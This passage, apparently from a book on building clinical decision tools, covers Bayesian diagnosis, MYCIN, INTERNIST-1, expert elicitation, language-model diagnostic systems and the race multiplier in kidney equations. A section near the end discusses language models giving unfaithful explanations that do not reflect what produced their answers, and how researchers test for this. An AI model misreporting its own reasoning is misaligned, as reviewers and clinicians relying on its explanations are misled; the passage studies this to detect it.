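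The nurse may also confuse how often infected babies look pale (50% in the hospital's invented records) with how often pale babies are infected (21%). Interviewers can reduce this confusion by asking only for the first figure and using Bayes' rule to calculate the second. David Heckerman, a computer scientist and physician, gives two reasons for this in *The Certainty-Factor Model*. Doctors prefer to judge how likely a symptom is given a disease, and that figure is a fairly stable property of the disease. The likelihood of the disease given the symptom changes whenever the disease, or another cause of the same symptom, becomes more or less common.

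Clinicians' direct estimates of disease probability can be far off. *Estimating disease likelihood* comments on a survey that asked clinicians for such estimates in three scenarios. Only slightly more than half came within 20 percentage points of the "correct" figure for angina and for stroke, and fewer than one in ten did for deep vein thrombosis, a blood clot usually in the leg. Most of the errors were overestimates. According to the commentary, though, each "correct" figure was itself the average of a range, and any value in the range would probably have led to the same treatment. That makes some of the errors less serious, but it doesn't explain why most were overestimates.

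### The Leeds experiments

In the early 1970s, Tim de Dombal and colleagues at the General Infirmary in Leeds tested whether such errors matter when a computer does the arithmetic. Their program used Bayes' rule to choose among seven common causes of acute abdominal pain, with probabilities from a survey of real patients.

The first experiment ran for 11 months in 1971 and covered 304 emergency patients on one surgical unit. The researchers gave the program the findings that the registrar, a mid-grade doctor, had collected on first seeing each patient. They hid the program's answer from the clinicians so that it couldn't affect treatment. The final diagnosis, usually made during surgery, was the reference standard.

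| Source of the diagnosis | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Program, using survey data | 91.8% (279 of 304) |
| Most senior clinician to see the patient | 79.6% (242 of 304) |
| Registrars | 77.0% |
| House surgeons, the most junior doctors | 72.2% (of 266 patients they saw) |
| Diagnosis on admission | 44.8% |

The senior clinicians often saw patients hours later, when the signs were clearer, so the comparison favoured them. The program's 25 failures included eight patients whose disease was not on its list and two whose findings the clinicians could not agree on. Excluding those ten patients, its accuracy was 94.9%. The program identified 84 of the 85 cases of appendicitis, compared with 75 for the senior clinicians. It misclassified six cases of harmless pain as appendicitis, compared with 27 for the senior clinicians.

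This result can't show whether the program did better because it had better numbers or because it combined them better. A second experiment, also published in 1972, separated the two explanations. Some researchers hoped that clinicians' estimates could replace expensive surveys, so the team collected estimates and ran the program on them. Hasman reports in *Computer-Aided Diagnosis of Abdominal Pain* that performance fell significantly, but doesn't say by how much. The team concluded that large surveys were still necessary.

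The method of combining the findings had not changed, so the clinicians' numbers must have caused the drop. This result applies most directly to common conditions, where a survey can include enough patients. For a disease that doctors at a hospital see twice a year, the hospital's records may be no better than an experienced doctor's estimate.

Survey data can also mislead when another hospital adopts a tool built on them. Hasman describes two such problems with the Leeds program. Hospitals with different referral policies had different base rates, and their clinicians sometimes used the same term for different findings. This inconsistent terminology could make the program dangerous. In Leeds, the team had guarded against it by testing whether clinicians agreed on each item and leaving out items they interpreted very differently.

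### The nurse's numbers and the hospital's

The same comparison is easy to make for the newborn tool. All the figures below are invented, and the base rate is 5%.

| | Nurse's estimates | Hospital records |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Infected babies who look pale | 80% | 50% |
| Uninfected babies who look pale | 5% | 10% |
| Likelihood ratio | 16 | 5 |
| Chance that a pale baby is infected | 46% | 21% |

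With the nurse's estimates, the cue raises the odds from 1:19 to 16:19, which is a probability of 16 ÷ 35, or 46%.

The nurse's estimate was off by 30 percentage points for infected babies and only 5 for uninfected ones, but the smaller error distorts the result slightly more. Correcting only the figure for infected babies lowers the calculated probability of infection from 46% to 34%, while correcting only the figure for uninfected babies lowers it to 30%, because doubling that figure halves the likelihood ratio. Interviewers who want to know how informative a cue is should therefore spend at least as much time asking about uninfected babies as about infected ones.

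### Counting the same evidence twice

Suppose the team now adds fast pulse, which the records show in 60% of infected babies and 15% of uninfected ones, a likelihood ratio of 4. If the tool treats the two cues as independent, it multiplies 5 by 4 and gets odds of 20 to 19, a 51% chance of infection.

But a long procedure can leave a healthy baby both pale and upset, and being upset raises the pulse. Suppose 40% of pale uninfected babies have a fast pulse, as do 60% of pale infected babies, the same figure as before. Once staff know that a baby is pale, a fast pulse has a likelihood ratio of only 60 ÷ 40, or 1.5. The odds become 7.5 to 19, and the chance of infection is 28%.

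Among 2,000 babies, 100 are infected and 30 of those have both signs. A tool that assumes the two signs are independent predicts that about 29 uninfected babies will also have both, but the real number is 76. The error grows if the team also uses the nurse's estimates for pallor, because the tool then multiplies 16 by 4 and reports a 77% chance of infection in a baby whose real chance is 28%.

With two cues, the team can count the babies who have both, but with ten, most combinations will be too rare to count. The team could then merge closely related cues into one, use regression to estimate all the weights together, or build a network that includes the shared cause. Each of these needs either patient data or a good idea of why the cues occur together.

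### MYCIN's certainty factors

The developers of MYCIN had hoped to avoid this problem. The Bayesian programs of the time assumed that findings were independent, which was often untrue, and doctors did not have the data to fill in the probabilities anyway. Edward Shortliffe and Bruce Buchanan replaced probabilities with the certainty factors attached to MYCIN's rules, which run from −1 to 1 and measure a change in belief. When two rules both support a conclusion, MYCIN combines their factors like this:

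combined factor = x + y − (x × y)

Factors of 0.6 and 0.5 combine to give 0.6 + 0.5 − (0.6 × 0.5), or 0.8. In effect, the first rule leaves 0.4 of doubt and the second removes half of it. The total can approach 1 but never exceed it.

In *Probabilistic Interpretation for MYCIN's Certainty Factors*, Heckerman (1985) showed that this formula matches ordinary probability more closely than its inventors intended. For evidence in favour of a conclusion, a certainty factor can stand for a likelihood ratio:

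certainty factor = 1 − (1 ÷ likelihood ratio)

A factor of 0.6 then corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 2.5, and 0.5 corresponds to 2. Multiplying the ratios gives 5, which converts back to a factor of 0.8. MYCIN was in effect multiplying likelihood ratios, so it relied on the independence assumption it was supposed to avoid. Heckerman pointed out that this assumption rarely holds in practice. In the newborn example, pallor has a factor of 0.8 and fast pulse 0.75. They combine to 0.95, which corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 20, with exactly the same double counting as before.

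Heckerman's later overview uses news of the Chernobyl disaster to illustrate the problem. Together, radio, television and newspaper reports of thousands of deaths are strong evidence, but they are much weaker if all three came from one source. Certainty factors treat both situations the same way.

A certainty factor is also easy to mistake for a probability. Pallor's factor of 0.8 looks like an 80% chance of infection, but at a 5% base rate the chance is 21%. *Probabilistic Reasoning and Certainty Factors* (Adams, 1976) showed that leaving out base rates can even put diagnoses in the wrong order. In its example, evidence raises the probability of one condition from 80% to 90% and of another from 20% to 80%. MYCIN's original definition gives the first a factor of 0.5 and the second 0.75, so the less likely condition ranks higher.

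MYCIN nevertheless gave good advice, and its developers tested how much the exact numbers mattered. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, a chapter from the project, describes an experiment in which William Clancey and Gregory Cooper reran ten meningitis cases with rounded certainty factors. When they rounded every factor to the nearest 0.2, the list of suspected organisms changed in three cases, but the recommended treatment did not change in any. When they allowed only 0, 0.5 and 1, the list changed in nine cases, but the treatment changed in only three.

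The developers reasoned that one antibiotic often covers many organisms, so a wrong list of organisms can still lead to the right drug. MYCIN's chains of reasoning were also short, and a single rule often settled a conclusion, so errors had few chances to build up. Ten cases are too few to prove much, and other tools may not have this margin for error. Adams expected the method to do worse in fields with longer chains of reasoning.

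The chapter also acknowledges that most of the factors mixed probability with costs and benefits. One rule recommends treating burned patients for *Pseudomonas* but omits several other bacteria that also infect burns. *Pseudomonas* infections are often fatal and resist most common antibiotics, so the team gave them extra weight. That may be good medicine, but readers can't tell from the number how likely the infection is and how dangerous it would be. If a better antibiotic made the infection less dangerous but no less likely, the team couldn't update the number without guessing how much of it reflected likelihood.

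Shortliffe himself later moved on. With Heckerman, he wrote *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks*, which recommends Bayesian networks as a replacement.

### INTERNIST-1's scores

Getting numbers was harder for INTERNIST-1 because it covered over 500 diseases and about 3,550 findings. In *INTERNIST-1, An Experimental Computer-Based Diagnostic Consultant for General Internal Medicine*, Miller, Pople and Myers (1982) explain that the medical literature mostly lacked the figures they needed, so they used rough scales based on the literature and expert judgment. Building the knowledge base took 15 person-years.

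Each link between a finding and a disease had two numbers. The evoking strength, from 0 to 5, was how strongly the finding should make a doctor think of the disease. The frequency, from 1 to 5, was how often patients with the disease have the finding. These numbers are coarse answers to the two questions that the newborn nurse might confuse, but experts at least had to answer them separately.

Fever in alcoholic hepatitis, a liver disease, shows why both are useful. Its evoking strength is 0 because fever has too many other causes, but its frequency is 4 because most patients with the disease have one. The program turned the scales into points:

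| Scale value | Points if the finding is present (evoking strength) | Points if it is absent (frequency) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | +1 | not used |
| 1 | +4 | −1 |
| 2 | +10 | −4 |
| 3 | +20 | −7 |
| 4 | +40 | −15 |
| 5 | +80 | −30 |

A fever therefore added only 1 point to the score for alcoholic hepatitis, while its absence subtracted 15. The program also subtracted points for important findings that the disease could not explain, and added points for diseases linked to one it had already diagnosed. It settled on a diagnosis when the highest-scoring disease was at least 90 points ahead of the next.

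Evoking strength has the disease's base rate built into it. A value of 3 means that the disease is the most common cause of the finding, which may be true in one hospital and false in another. A hospital with different patients would have to revise thousands of these values, whereas with a program that uses Bayes' rule, it would need only a new base rate for each disease.

The scores also counted related findings twice. When the blood level of one form of bilirubin, a yellow waste product, is raised, it usually appears in the urine too. The program gave full points for both findings, which unfairly favoured the most common explanation. Miller and colleagues proposed adding an intermediate state, abnormal handling of bilirubin, which would earn the points once. This is the same remedy as adding a shared cause to a network.

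Miller and colleagues tested INTERNIST-1 on 19 difficult published cases with a total of 43 major diagnoses. The program made 25 of these diagnoses, the hospital's doctors made 28, and the experts who discussed the cases in print made 35. The researchers had excluded cases with diseases missing from the knowledge base, so the program would have done worse on a random sample. The test provides little evidence about the points, because the researchers thought the program's performance came mainly from how it grouped competing diagnoses.

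### Better ways to ask for a number

The newborn unit's charts don't record whether a baby fusses during a nappy change, so the hospital has to ask experts how much weight to give that cue, or leave it out. Structured elicitation is a family of procedures for getting such numerical estimates from experts with less bias.

*Reference Case Methods for Expert Elicitation in Health Care Decision Making* recommends asking experts about quantities they might observe directly. For example, a nurse can estimate how many of 100 infected babies would lie still during a nappy change, but cannot directly observe a likelihood ratio. The expert also gives a range, which shows how certain they are.

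One well-known procedure is SHELF, the Sheffield Elicitation Framework. *Dietary reference values for sodium* describes it as starting with each expert answering privately and giving reasons. The group then discusses the answers and agrees on a single judgment, which is not meant to be an average or a compromise. Seven experts used the procedure for *Cumulative dietary risk characterisation of pesticides that have chronic effects*, and the facilitator asked them what a rational, impartial observer would conclude after hearing the whole discussion. That exercise was based on guidance that advises a maximum of six to eight experts.

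During discussion, one nurse can point out that another is thinking only of premature babies. A senior doctor can also persuade everyone to accept a mistake, although the private first round leaves a record of what people thought beforehand.

Roger Cooke's method, also called the Classical Model, tests experts by asking them some questions whose answers the researchers already know, alongside the real ones. The newborn unit could take these test questions from its own records, for example by asking what share of last year's infected babies had a fever. Each nurse would give a range that they are 90% sure contains the answer. A nurse whose ranges contain the answer only four times out of ten is overconfident. A nurse could avoid mistakes by always answering "0 to 100%", so the method also rewards narrow ranges. It multiplies the two scores to weight each expert's answers.

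Cooke's method has more evidence behind it than SHELF, though much of that evidence comes from Cooke and collaborators. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke) examined 33 professional studies from 2006 to 2015, and weighting experts by performance beat weighting them equally in all but one. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) looked at single best predictions, using the midpoint of the experts' combined ranges. Performance weighting improved these predictions by 58%, and equal weighting by 29%.

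The main objection is that many of these comparisons scored the method on the same questions that set the weights. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) makes this point about an earlier set of 45 cases, in which Cooke's method beat equal weights 44 times, and adds that success was measured with the method's own scoring formula. Colson and Cooke's count of 33 studies also relies on the questions that set the weights, and they acknowledge that a true test on new questions is rarely possible. Williams, Wilson and Wilson (2020), in *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF*, cite other studies in which equal weights did about as well or only slightly worse.

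Weighting experts probably helps most when some of them are unreliable. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) combined answers from language models and found that simple averaging was competitive when every model was strong, but Cooke's weights had a clearer advantage when the group included unreliable models.

Test questions are useful even if the hospital then weights everyone equally. Colson and Cooke found that fewer than a third of the individual experts in the 33 studies were statistically accurate, so relying on one untested nurse is a considerable risk. The evidence on other details is thin. *Reference Case Methods* found that almost no choice of procedure has much empirical support, and Soares, Sharples and colleagues (2018) reached a similar conclusion in *Experiences of Structured Elicitation for Model-Based Cost-Effectiveness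 Analyses*.

### From a probability to an action

When a baby has a 28% chance of infection, whether the night nurse should call for a test depends on how bad it is to miss an infection compared with testing a healthy baby. An unnecessary test means a needle, lost blood and waking a doctor.

Let p be the probability of infection, M the harm of missing an infection and H the harm of an unnecessary test. If staff don't test, the expected harm is p × M. If they do, it is (1 − p) × H. Testing is better when the first is larger, which happens when p is above this threshold:

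threshold = H ÷ (H + M)

If missing an infection is nine times as bad as an unnecessary test, the threshold for testing is 1 ÷ 10, or 10%. If it is three times as bad, the threshold is 25%. The formula applies to a test that finds every infection. A less accurate test is less useful, so its threshold is higher. Starting antibiotics needs a separate threshold because giving them to a healthy baby does more harm than a blood test.

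The invented figures for pallor and pulse divide 2,000 babies into four groups:

| Signs | Infected | Uninfected | Chance of infection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pale, fast pulse | 30 | 76 | 28% |
| Pale, normal pulse | 20 | 114 | 15% |
| Not pale, fast pulse | 30 | 209 | 13% |
| Neither | 20 | 1,501 | 1% |

With a threshold of 25%, the tool recommends testing only the first group, and those 106 tests find 30 of the 100 infected babies. With a threshold of 10%, it recommends testing the first three groups, and those 479 tests find 80 infected babies but include 399 unnecessary tests.

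The threshold also determines which errors in the probabilities matter. Double counting raised the estimate for the first group from 28% to 51%, but both figures are above 25%, so the advice stays the same. The nurse's overestimate for pallor is more serious. If pallor is the only finding entered, the nurse's numbers give 46% and the records give 21%, so with a 25% threshold the error changes the advice. The team should check its numbers most carefully where a plausible error would have this effect.

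Clinicians may find it hard to say how many unnecessary tests they would accept to catch one infection, but their habits imply an answer. The nurse calls the doctor about pale babies if their pulse is fast but not if it is normal. If the nurse's sense of the risks matches the table, the nurse's threshold is between 15% and 28%, which means the nurse treats a missed infection as roughly three to six times as bad as an unnecessary test. The unit's doctors might say it is 100 times as bad, which would put their threshold at about 1%. The tool would then have to recommend a test for every baby in the table, including the 1,521 with neither sign. The hospital should settle that disagreement openly and store the threshold separately from the probabilities, so that changing one doesn't alter the other.

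## Using language models to extract or supply the reasoning

Interviewing clinicians and getting rules and probabilities from them takes time, and the best nurse on the newborn unit has little to spare. A language model could do some of this work by imitating published expert reasoning, searching patients' notes for useful cues, writing the rules, or extracting information from each baby's record that fixed rules then use to make the decision. Each use needs different checks because the model's mistakes affect a different part of the system.

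### Imitating published experts

The *New England Journal of Medicine* has published case conferences since 1923. In each, an expert doctor receives the first part of a difficult real case and reasons through a differential diagnosis, the list of diseases that could explain it. The article then gives the later test results and the final diagnosis. *Teaching large language models to reason like expert diagnosticians* (Buckley, Conci and colleagues, 2025) describes Dr. CaBot, a system that writes like these experts.

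Given a new case, the software finds the two most similar cases among more than 6,000 older ones. It passes the experts' discussions of those two to a language model, usually OpenAI's o3, with instructions to reproduce their style. The model then runs up to 25 searches of about 1.6 million abstracts from medical journals and writes a discussion with citations. It can also produce narrated slides, and the developers told it to include "uh" and "um" in the narration.

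Using a language model to supply the reasoning skips elicitation and encoding. The medical knowledge comes from the model's training and the literature search, so doctors have no knowledge base to read and correct.

Five internal medicine physicians read pairs of discussions, one by Dr. CaBot and one by the journal's expert, without knowing which was which. They misjudged the source in 46 of 62 trials, counting one "unsure" answer as a mistake. Buckley and colleagues conclude that the physicians could not tell the two apart, but random guessing would have produced about 31 mistakes, so the physicians probably noticed a difference and misinterpreted it. One said that Dr. CaBot's text had "human speech patterns" and the expert's had "AI speech patterns". The developers had adjusted their prompts to match the published format, for example by discouraging bullet points and leaving out concluding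 sections, so the test partly measured how well they had imitated that format.

The physicians also rated 44 of the discussions for quality, and Dr. CaBot scored higher than the experts on all four measures, including how well it justified each diagnosis. These ratings are better evidence than the guessing task, but they show only that doctors found the arguments convincing.

A harder test used referral letters for 72 patients whose diseases earlier doctors had failed to diagnose. With a newer model, GPT-5.4, Dr. CaBot named the specific disease or gene for 46 of them. But for 46 of the 72 patients, the reference diagnosis was only a suggestion that specialists had made from the records. In a subset of 26 letters that did not mention the diagnosis, Buckley and colleagues found that the system named it in only eight.

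For the newborn unit, Dr. CaBot has the same drawback as a vignette. It starts from a written case, so somebody must already have noticed that the baby is pale.

### Suggesting predictors from patient notes

Feng, Kothari and colleagues (2026) at the University of California, San Francisco gave the language model a narrower job and kept clinicians involved. *Human-AI co-design for clinical prediction models* introduces HACHI, a method for building short scoring tools out of yes-or-no questions. The finished tool is a weighted sum, like the equations that researchers fit to clinicians' judgments, but its weights are fit to patient outcomes instead.

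The software works through a loop:

1. A language model lists the key phrases in each patient's notes.
2. A regression finds which phrases go with the outcome.
3. The model turns the most promising phrases into questions, such as whether the patient lost consciousness.
4. The model answers each question for every patient by reading the notes.
5. The software tries each new question in place of an old one and keeps it if predictions improve.

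After a full run, clinicians and data scientists review the questions, the weights and the patients the tool got wrong. They then change the instructions or the data and start another round.

One team used HACHI to predict which children arriving at an emergency department after a head injury had a traumatic brain injury. The team used records from two hospitals, covering 400 children with a brain injury and 400 without, and allowed HACHI five questions. They measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen child with a brain injury gets a higher score than a randomly chosen child without one. AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect tool.

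| Round | AUC | What the team noticed | What it changed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.92 | One question asked whether the note mentioned a coma score. Another asked about a brain bleed, which staff usually learn of from a scan. | Questions had to be about the patient, and children whose notes already gave the diagnosis or scan result were removed |
| 2 | 0.90 | A normal coma score raised the predicted risk | Each answer had to move the risk in the direction the language model expected |
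| 3 | 0.90 | The AUC was 0.93 at one hospital and 0.71 at the other | The two hospitals got equal weight |
| 4 | 0.91 | The AUC was now 0.93 and 0.86 | The team stopped |

The first version had the highest AUC but was the worst tool. Its AUC was high partly because another hospital had already scanned many of the children with a "brain bleed", so their notes contained the diagnosis. On the cleaned data, its AUC fell to 0.88. Software that selected the version with the highest AUC would have chosen this one over all the later versions.

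The final questions covered loss of consciousness, altered mental state, headache, head trauma and normal walking. At a setting that caught 91% of the injured children, the tool correctly cleared 81% of the others. PECARN, the checklist doctors most often use for this decision, caught 94% and cleared 56%. The comparison favours HACHI somewhat, because the team worked out PECARN's answers from written notes, whereas doctors normally apply it while examining the child. HACHI was also tuned to these two hospitals, and the team had seen its results there before making the last changes.

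After round 2, every cue had to point in the direction the language model predicted. This requirement removes some nonsense, but it can also remove discoveries, which could cause trouble on a newborn unit. When Crandall and Getchell-Reiter interviewed neonatal nurses, a few of the cues they collected were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. A model trained mostly on writing about adults might reject those cues.

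A second team predicted which adults would develop acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, after general surgery. The team mainly supplied missing ideas. The default instructions covered only the patient, but the team noted that the type of operation often matters more. Its anaesthetist suggested further risk factors, such as the length of the operation. With these changes, the AUC rose from 0.60 to 0.70. It rose to 0.73 when the team also required precise definitions, such as a pulse above 100 instead of "fast". The anaesthetist also suspected that patients' regular medicines would help predict the injury, but none of the ten final questions was about them.

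On patients from a later period, the second version scored 0.77 and the third 0.76, so most of the improvement lasted, but the precise definitions added nothing. An older score for the same problem reached 0.67. Even so, at a setting that identified 92% of the patients who developed kidney injury, HACHI's tool correctly ruled it out in only 31% of those who did not.

The teams spent one to two hours on each review. UCSF's *How New AI Framework Can Help Doctors Build Better Tools* (2026) puts the total at under eight hours for a process that often takes months. It says tests in real clinics are still to come. Both teams included people who had designed the method, so another hospital might need longer. A hospital would also have to adjust the predicted risks, because half of the patients in these datasets had the condition, a far higher share than among its usual patients.

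### Writing readable rules

A language model can also write the whole decision procedure. *Medical Heuristic Learning* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which the model writes a short computer program made of if-then rules or points. The program runs without the model, so the same patient always gets the same answer.

The model starts with two tables, one summarising how each measurement in the patient data relates to the outcome, and one that it fills in from its own medical knowledge with an expected direction, a reason and a suggested threshold for each measurement. It then writes a first program, with a comment explaining each branch. The software shows the model some of the patients the program got wrong, along with some it had got right before the latest change, and the model makes a small edit. The software keeps every version and picks the one that performs best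 on a separate set of patients.

In one run on hospital patients, the first version labelled almost everybody as positive, with a sensitivity of about 95% and a specificity of about 15%. The software eventually selected the tenth version, which balanced the two much better. A reader can trace which thresholds changed and why the model proposed each change, much as MYCIN's developers could trace a rule to its author.

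Xu and colleagues report that the method outperformed other methods most when there was little data. With only ten training patients, it scored 0.62 at identifying depression from blood measurements, compared with 0.41 for a standard rule-learning method. These are F1 scores, which combine sensitivity with the share of positive results that are correct. But half of the test patients had depression, so labelling everyone as depressed would have scored 0.67. Even with 1,000 training patients, the best average score on this task was only 0.664 across five language models, two of them tested at two reasoning settings. The depression result therefore shows that the method beat the others on this measure, but not that its rules were useful. The method did better on the hospital data, where the best score was 0.73.

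Readable rules can also be medically wrong. The software checks that each program runs and has the right form, but Xu and colleagues acknowledge that these checks do not establish whether the medical reasons in the comments are correct. All the patient data were retrospective.

*Joint Optimization of Reasoning and Dual-Memory for Self-Learning Diagnostic Agent* (Li, Du and Guo, 2026) describes SEA, a diagnostic system that keeps a small store of recent cases with their outcomes. When the store fills up, the model removes some cases and summarises them as general rules in ordinary language, which it can consult later. This resembles the way clinicians are thought to build illness scripts from the patients they see.

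To test whether experience helped, the researchers gave several systems a series of emergency cases and revealed the right diagnosis after each one. SEA averaged 72% across the cases. GPT-5.2, a much larger model, scored 53% without the memory and 69% with it, so the stored cases and rules seem to help. But each system chose from a list of 200 diagnoses that always included the right one, and it received the answer immediately. The newborn nurse has no such list and sometimes never learns the answer.

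One physician, a resident in internal medicine, rated SEA's reasoning and rules out of 5. The averages were 4.2 for overall trust, 3.9 for usefulness, 3.9 for clinical correctness and 2.6 for relevance to the case. Li and colleagues regard the low relevance score as expected, because the rules are supposed to be general. However, the scale measured whether the reasoning used the important details of the case, and 2.6 falls between "weakly grounded" and "partially grounded". With a single rater, agreement can't be measured, and a second doctor might have trusted the rules much less.

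### Letting fixed rules decide

*More Reasoning Is Not Always Better* (Lu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) presents MedDEx, a system in which ordinary code, rather than the language model, makes the treatment decision. It is designed for treatment guidelines, which often already state the right choice for a given patient. The model reads the patient's record and fills in fixed fields. The code then uses those fields to follow the guideline and select an option, and the model writes a plan within that option.

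In one example, a patient has had a 1.8 cm lung tumour removed. One lymph node contained cancer, and the tumour has a particular mutation. The model extracts these facts, the code works out the cancer's stage and selects treatment after surgery, and the model recommends the drug that the patient's doctor chose. A rival system missed the lymph node. Because each step leaves a record, a reviewer can see whether a bad plan came from misreading the notes, from the rules or from the final write-up.

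Lu and colleagues compared MedDEx with systems in which the model made the decision, including some where several copies of a model discussed the case. On 7,458 cases covering 440 guidelines, MedDEx reached the guideline's conclusion 96% of the time using one small model and 92% using another. The best model-only systems reached it 84% and 75% of the time, respectively. But on a separate set of multiple-choice questions, MedDEx led by less than half a percentage point. Its advantage there was that it needed only two model calls per case, compared with about 21 for one of the discussion systems.

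The most informative comparison gave the model and the code identical facts about patients with lung cancer. Both had to choose which of nine guideline scenarios applied, and the researchers took the correct answer from the treating doctor's plan. The code chose correctly in 79.9% of cases, and the model in 59.5% when its prompt included the guideline's own entry rules. Telling the model to reason step by step barely changed that score, which was 58.3%, but raised its score on a coarser grouping of the scenarios from 75% to 94%, the same as the code's. Contrary to the paper's title, the extra reasoning did help the model find the right group of scenarios, although it still often chose the wrong scenario within that group.

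The rule code depended on accurate input from the model. When Lu and colleagues replaced the fixed fields and calculated stages with a free-text summary and the model's own guess at the stage, exact agreement fell from 67% to 25%. Even the full system, using the same model, got the complete cancer stage right in only 27% of the English-language cases. All the models in these tests had only about seven or eight billion parameters, and a much stronger model might follow a guideline well without help. The researchers used two far larger models, GPT-6-Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, to write the rule code, then checked it against the guidelines.

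This arrangement would suit the newborn unit better than the others if the hospital has already agreed on its decision tree. The model could read the night notes and record the baby's colour as "paler", "unchanged" or "not recorded", and the tree would decide whether to call the doctor. The hospital would have to make sure the model used "not recorded" rather than "unchanged" when the notes didn't mention colour.

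### Whether the written reasoning produced the answer

When Dr. CaBot writes that a normal scan makes a tumour unlikely, the scan may not have influenced its answer. A language model can reach an answer for one set of reasons and give a different set in its explanation. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it describes what led to the answer. An unfaithful explanation can still be medically correct, which makes it hard to spot by reading.

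Researchers can test whether a model's answer depends on its stated reason by changing that reason and seeing whether the answer changes. Buckley and colleagues did something similar when they removed the normal findings from their test cases. Doctors use these findings to rule out diseases, and the published experts often discuss them, but the models' accuracy in choosing the top diagnosis fell by only about 2 to 3% without them. This suggests that normal findings often had little effect on the models' first choice, even if a written discussion might feature them prominently. It isn't proof, because the abnormal findings may have been enough to identify the diagnosis in many cases, and the experiment did not compare individual explanations with individual answers.

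Lu and colleagues found more direct evidence that the quality of an explanation can vary independently of the answer. They kept the calculated cancer stages the same and changed only the explanations. Explanations built from the rules that had set each stage scored 71 out of 100 for reasoning, while the model's own explanations scored 46. The scores are rough because another language model assigned them, but a reviewer who judged the system by its explanations would have rated the same decisions differently depending on which explanations they read.

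Clinicians have the same problem, as did Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers, who praised the quality of identical stockings. But a model is much easier to test. The hospital could run the same kind of judgment analysis on it as on the nurse, using hundreds of invented babies. The model won't get tired, and it won't remember the previous baby if each case starts afresh. If its explanations keep mentioning pallor but its answers hardly change when the baby is pink instead of pale, the hospital should ignore the explanations.

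A program written by Medical Heuristic Learning avoids part of this problem because its rules produce the answer. But a model also writes the comments beside those rules, and they may not give the real reason for a rule. A comment might justify a pulse threshold by citing the body's response to infection when the model chose that number because it fixed three errors in the training data. MedDEx's decisions are traceable in the same way once the fixed fields are filled in, but the trace doesn't explain why the model filled in a field as it did. Somebody has to look at the original note to find that out.

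### How experts work and how they write

Even a perfectly faithful model could be imitating the wrong kind of reasoning. Buckley and colleagues describe the journal's conferences as teaching cases that show an idealised form of expert reasoning. The expert has time to prepare, and an editor has already gathered the relevant facts. At the bedside, facts arrive one at a time and the doctor has to decide which to look for next. A model trained on the published discussions learns how experts present a case to colleagues, with the false starts and hunches mostly left out.

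To test models on incomplete information, the researchers divided 377 of the cases into stages and revealed them in order. After the first stage, o3's list of diagnoses included the correct one in 27% of cases, and the list from GPT-4o, an older model, included it in 24%. By the fifth stage, these figures had risen by 28 and 15 percentage points. Both models were therefore much weaker at the point when a clinician has to choose the first tests. Some of this weakness is unavoidable, since the early facts may fit dozens of diseases. No doctors attempted the same stages for comparison, and newer models may do better. Still, a high score on complete cases is little guide to how well a model would assess a pale baby on the newborn unit before any test results are available.

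HACHI and Medical Heuristic Learning learn from outcomes instead of copying experts' prose, but they still depend on what staff recorded. The coma-score question in HACHI's first round is an example. Whether a doctor mentions the score probably reflects how worried the doctor was, so the tool was partly picking up clinicians' suspicions instead of the child's condition.

### Cheaper drafting and more checking

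Acquiring knowledge was the bottleneck for early expert systems. A language model can now draft a list of cues, a set of rules or a guideline in code in minutes, and most of the remaining work is finding what is wrong with the draft.

This saves time, as HACHI's eight hours suggest, but it changes the kind of expert the hospital needs. The head-injury team had to know that one hospital received children whom other hospitals had already scanned, and that the two hospitals saw different kinds of patients. Neither fact was a medical rule that the model could have looked up. The nurse who is best at spotting infection may not be the best person to notice such problems, so the hospital would also need someone who knows how its records are created.

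Checking also takes longer when a model drafts more. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model writes 300 rules about infection in newborns and a doctor needs ten minutes to check each one. That takes 50 hours, or 100 if a second doctor checks them independently. If 5% of the rules are wrong, the doctors have to find 15 wrong rules among 300 that will probably all be equally well written. A hospital might do better to ask for 20 rules and check them properly.

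Another model could do some of the checking. Buckley and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to judge whether lists of possible diagnoses included the correct one, and it agreed with physicians on 86% of 1,467 lists. That is good enough for comparing systems, but it still disagreed with them on about one list in seven, and judging whether a rule is safe is much harder than judging whether a list includes a diagnosis.

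These methods don't replace interviews for knowledge that nobody has written down. Neither HACHI nor a model writing rules from the charts could have discovered that it matters when a baby stops fussing, because the charts don't record it. Somebody would still have to learn about that cue from the nurse and then ask the night staff to start recording it.

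## How wrong or outdated heuristics get into a tool

Experts, guidelines and patient records can all supply rules that seem sound but are wrong. A team won't notice these errors if it only checks whether its software applies the rules as written, and some wrong rules have stayed in use for decades. Well-documented examples include an equation for kidney function, an X-ray grade for arthritis, a cancer treatment adviser and a model of pneumonia risk.

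### The race multiplier in kidney equations

Doctors judge kidney disease largely by the glomerular filtration rate (GFR), the amount of fluid the kidneys filter from the blood each minute. Measuring it directly is difficult, so laboratories estimate it from creatinine, a waste product of muscle that healthy kidneys clear from the blood. A high creatinine level usually means a low GFR, but muscular people produce more creatinine.

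The first widely used equation came out in 1999. According to *Role of Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate in Clinical Research*, studies had found that Black participants had more creatinine on average than other participants with the same measured GFR. An equation that ignored this would have underestimated GFR in the average Black participant, so the researchers added a multiplier of 1.21 for Black patients. They justified this by claiming that "on average, black persons have greater muscle mass than white persons". Obayemi, Fonteh and colleagues (2026), in *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation*, call this claim a misconception unsupported by evidence. An improved 2009 equation, CKD-EPI, lowered the multiplier to 1.159.

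The equation's multiplier gave every Black patient the same increase, whether muscular or frail. It seemed reasonable because it made the estimates fit the measurements on average, but an average difference between two groups does not show what causes it.

In the United States, people who need a kidney transplant start to build up waiting time when their estimated GFR falls to 20 or when they begin dialysis, and waiting time moves them up the list. Suppose a patient's estimate is 18 before the multiplier. If the patient is Black, the 2009 equation gives:

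18 × 1.159 = 20.9

This patient would not qualify, although a white patient with the same creatinine, age and sex would. For a Black patient to qualify, the figure before the multiplier had to fall to about 17.3 (20 ÷ 1.159).

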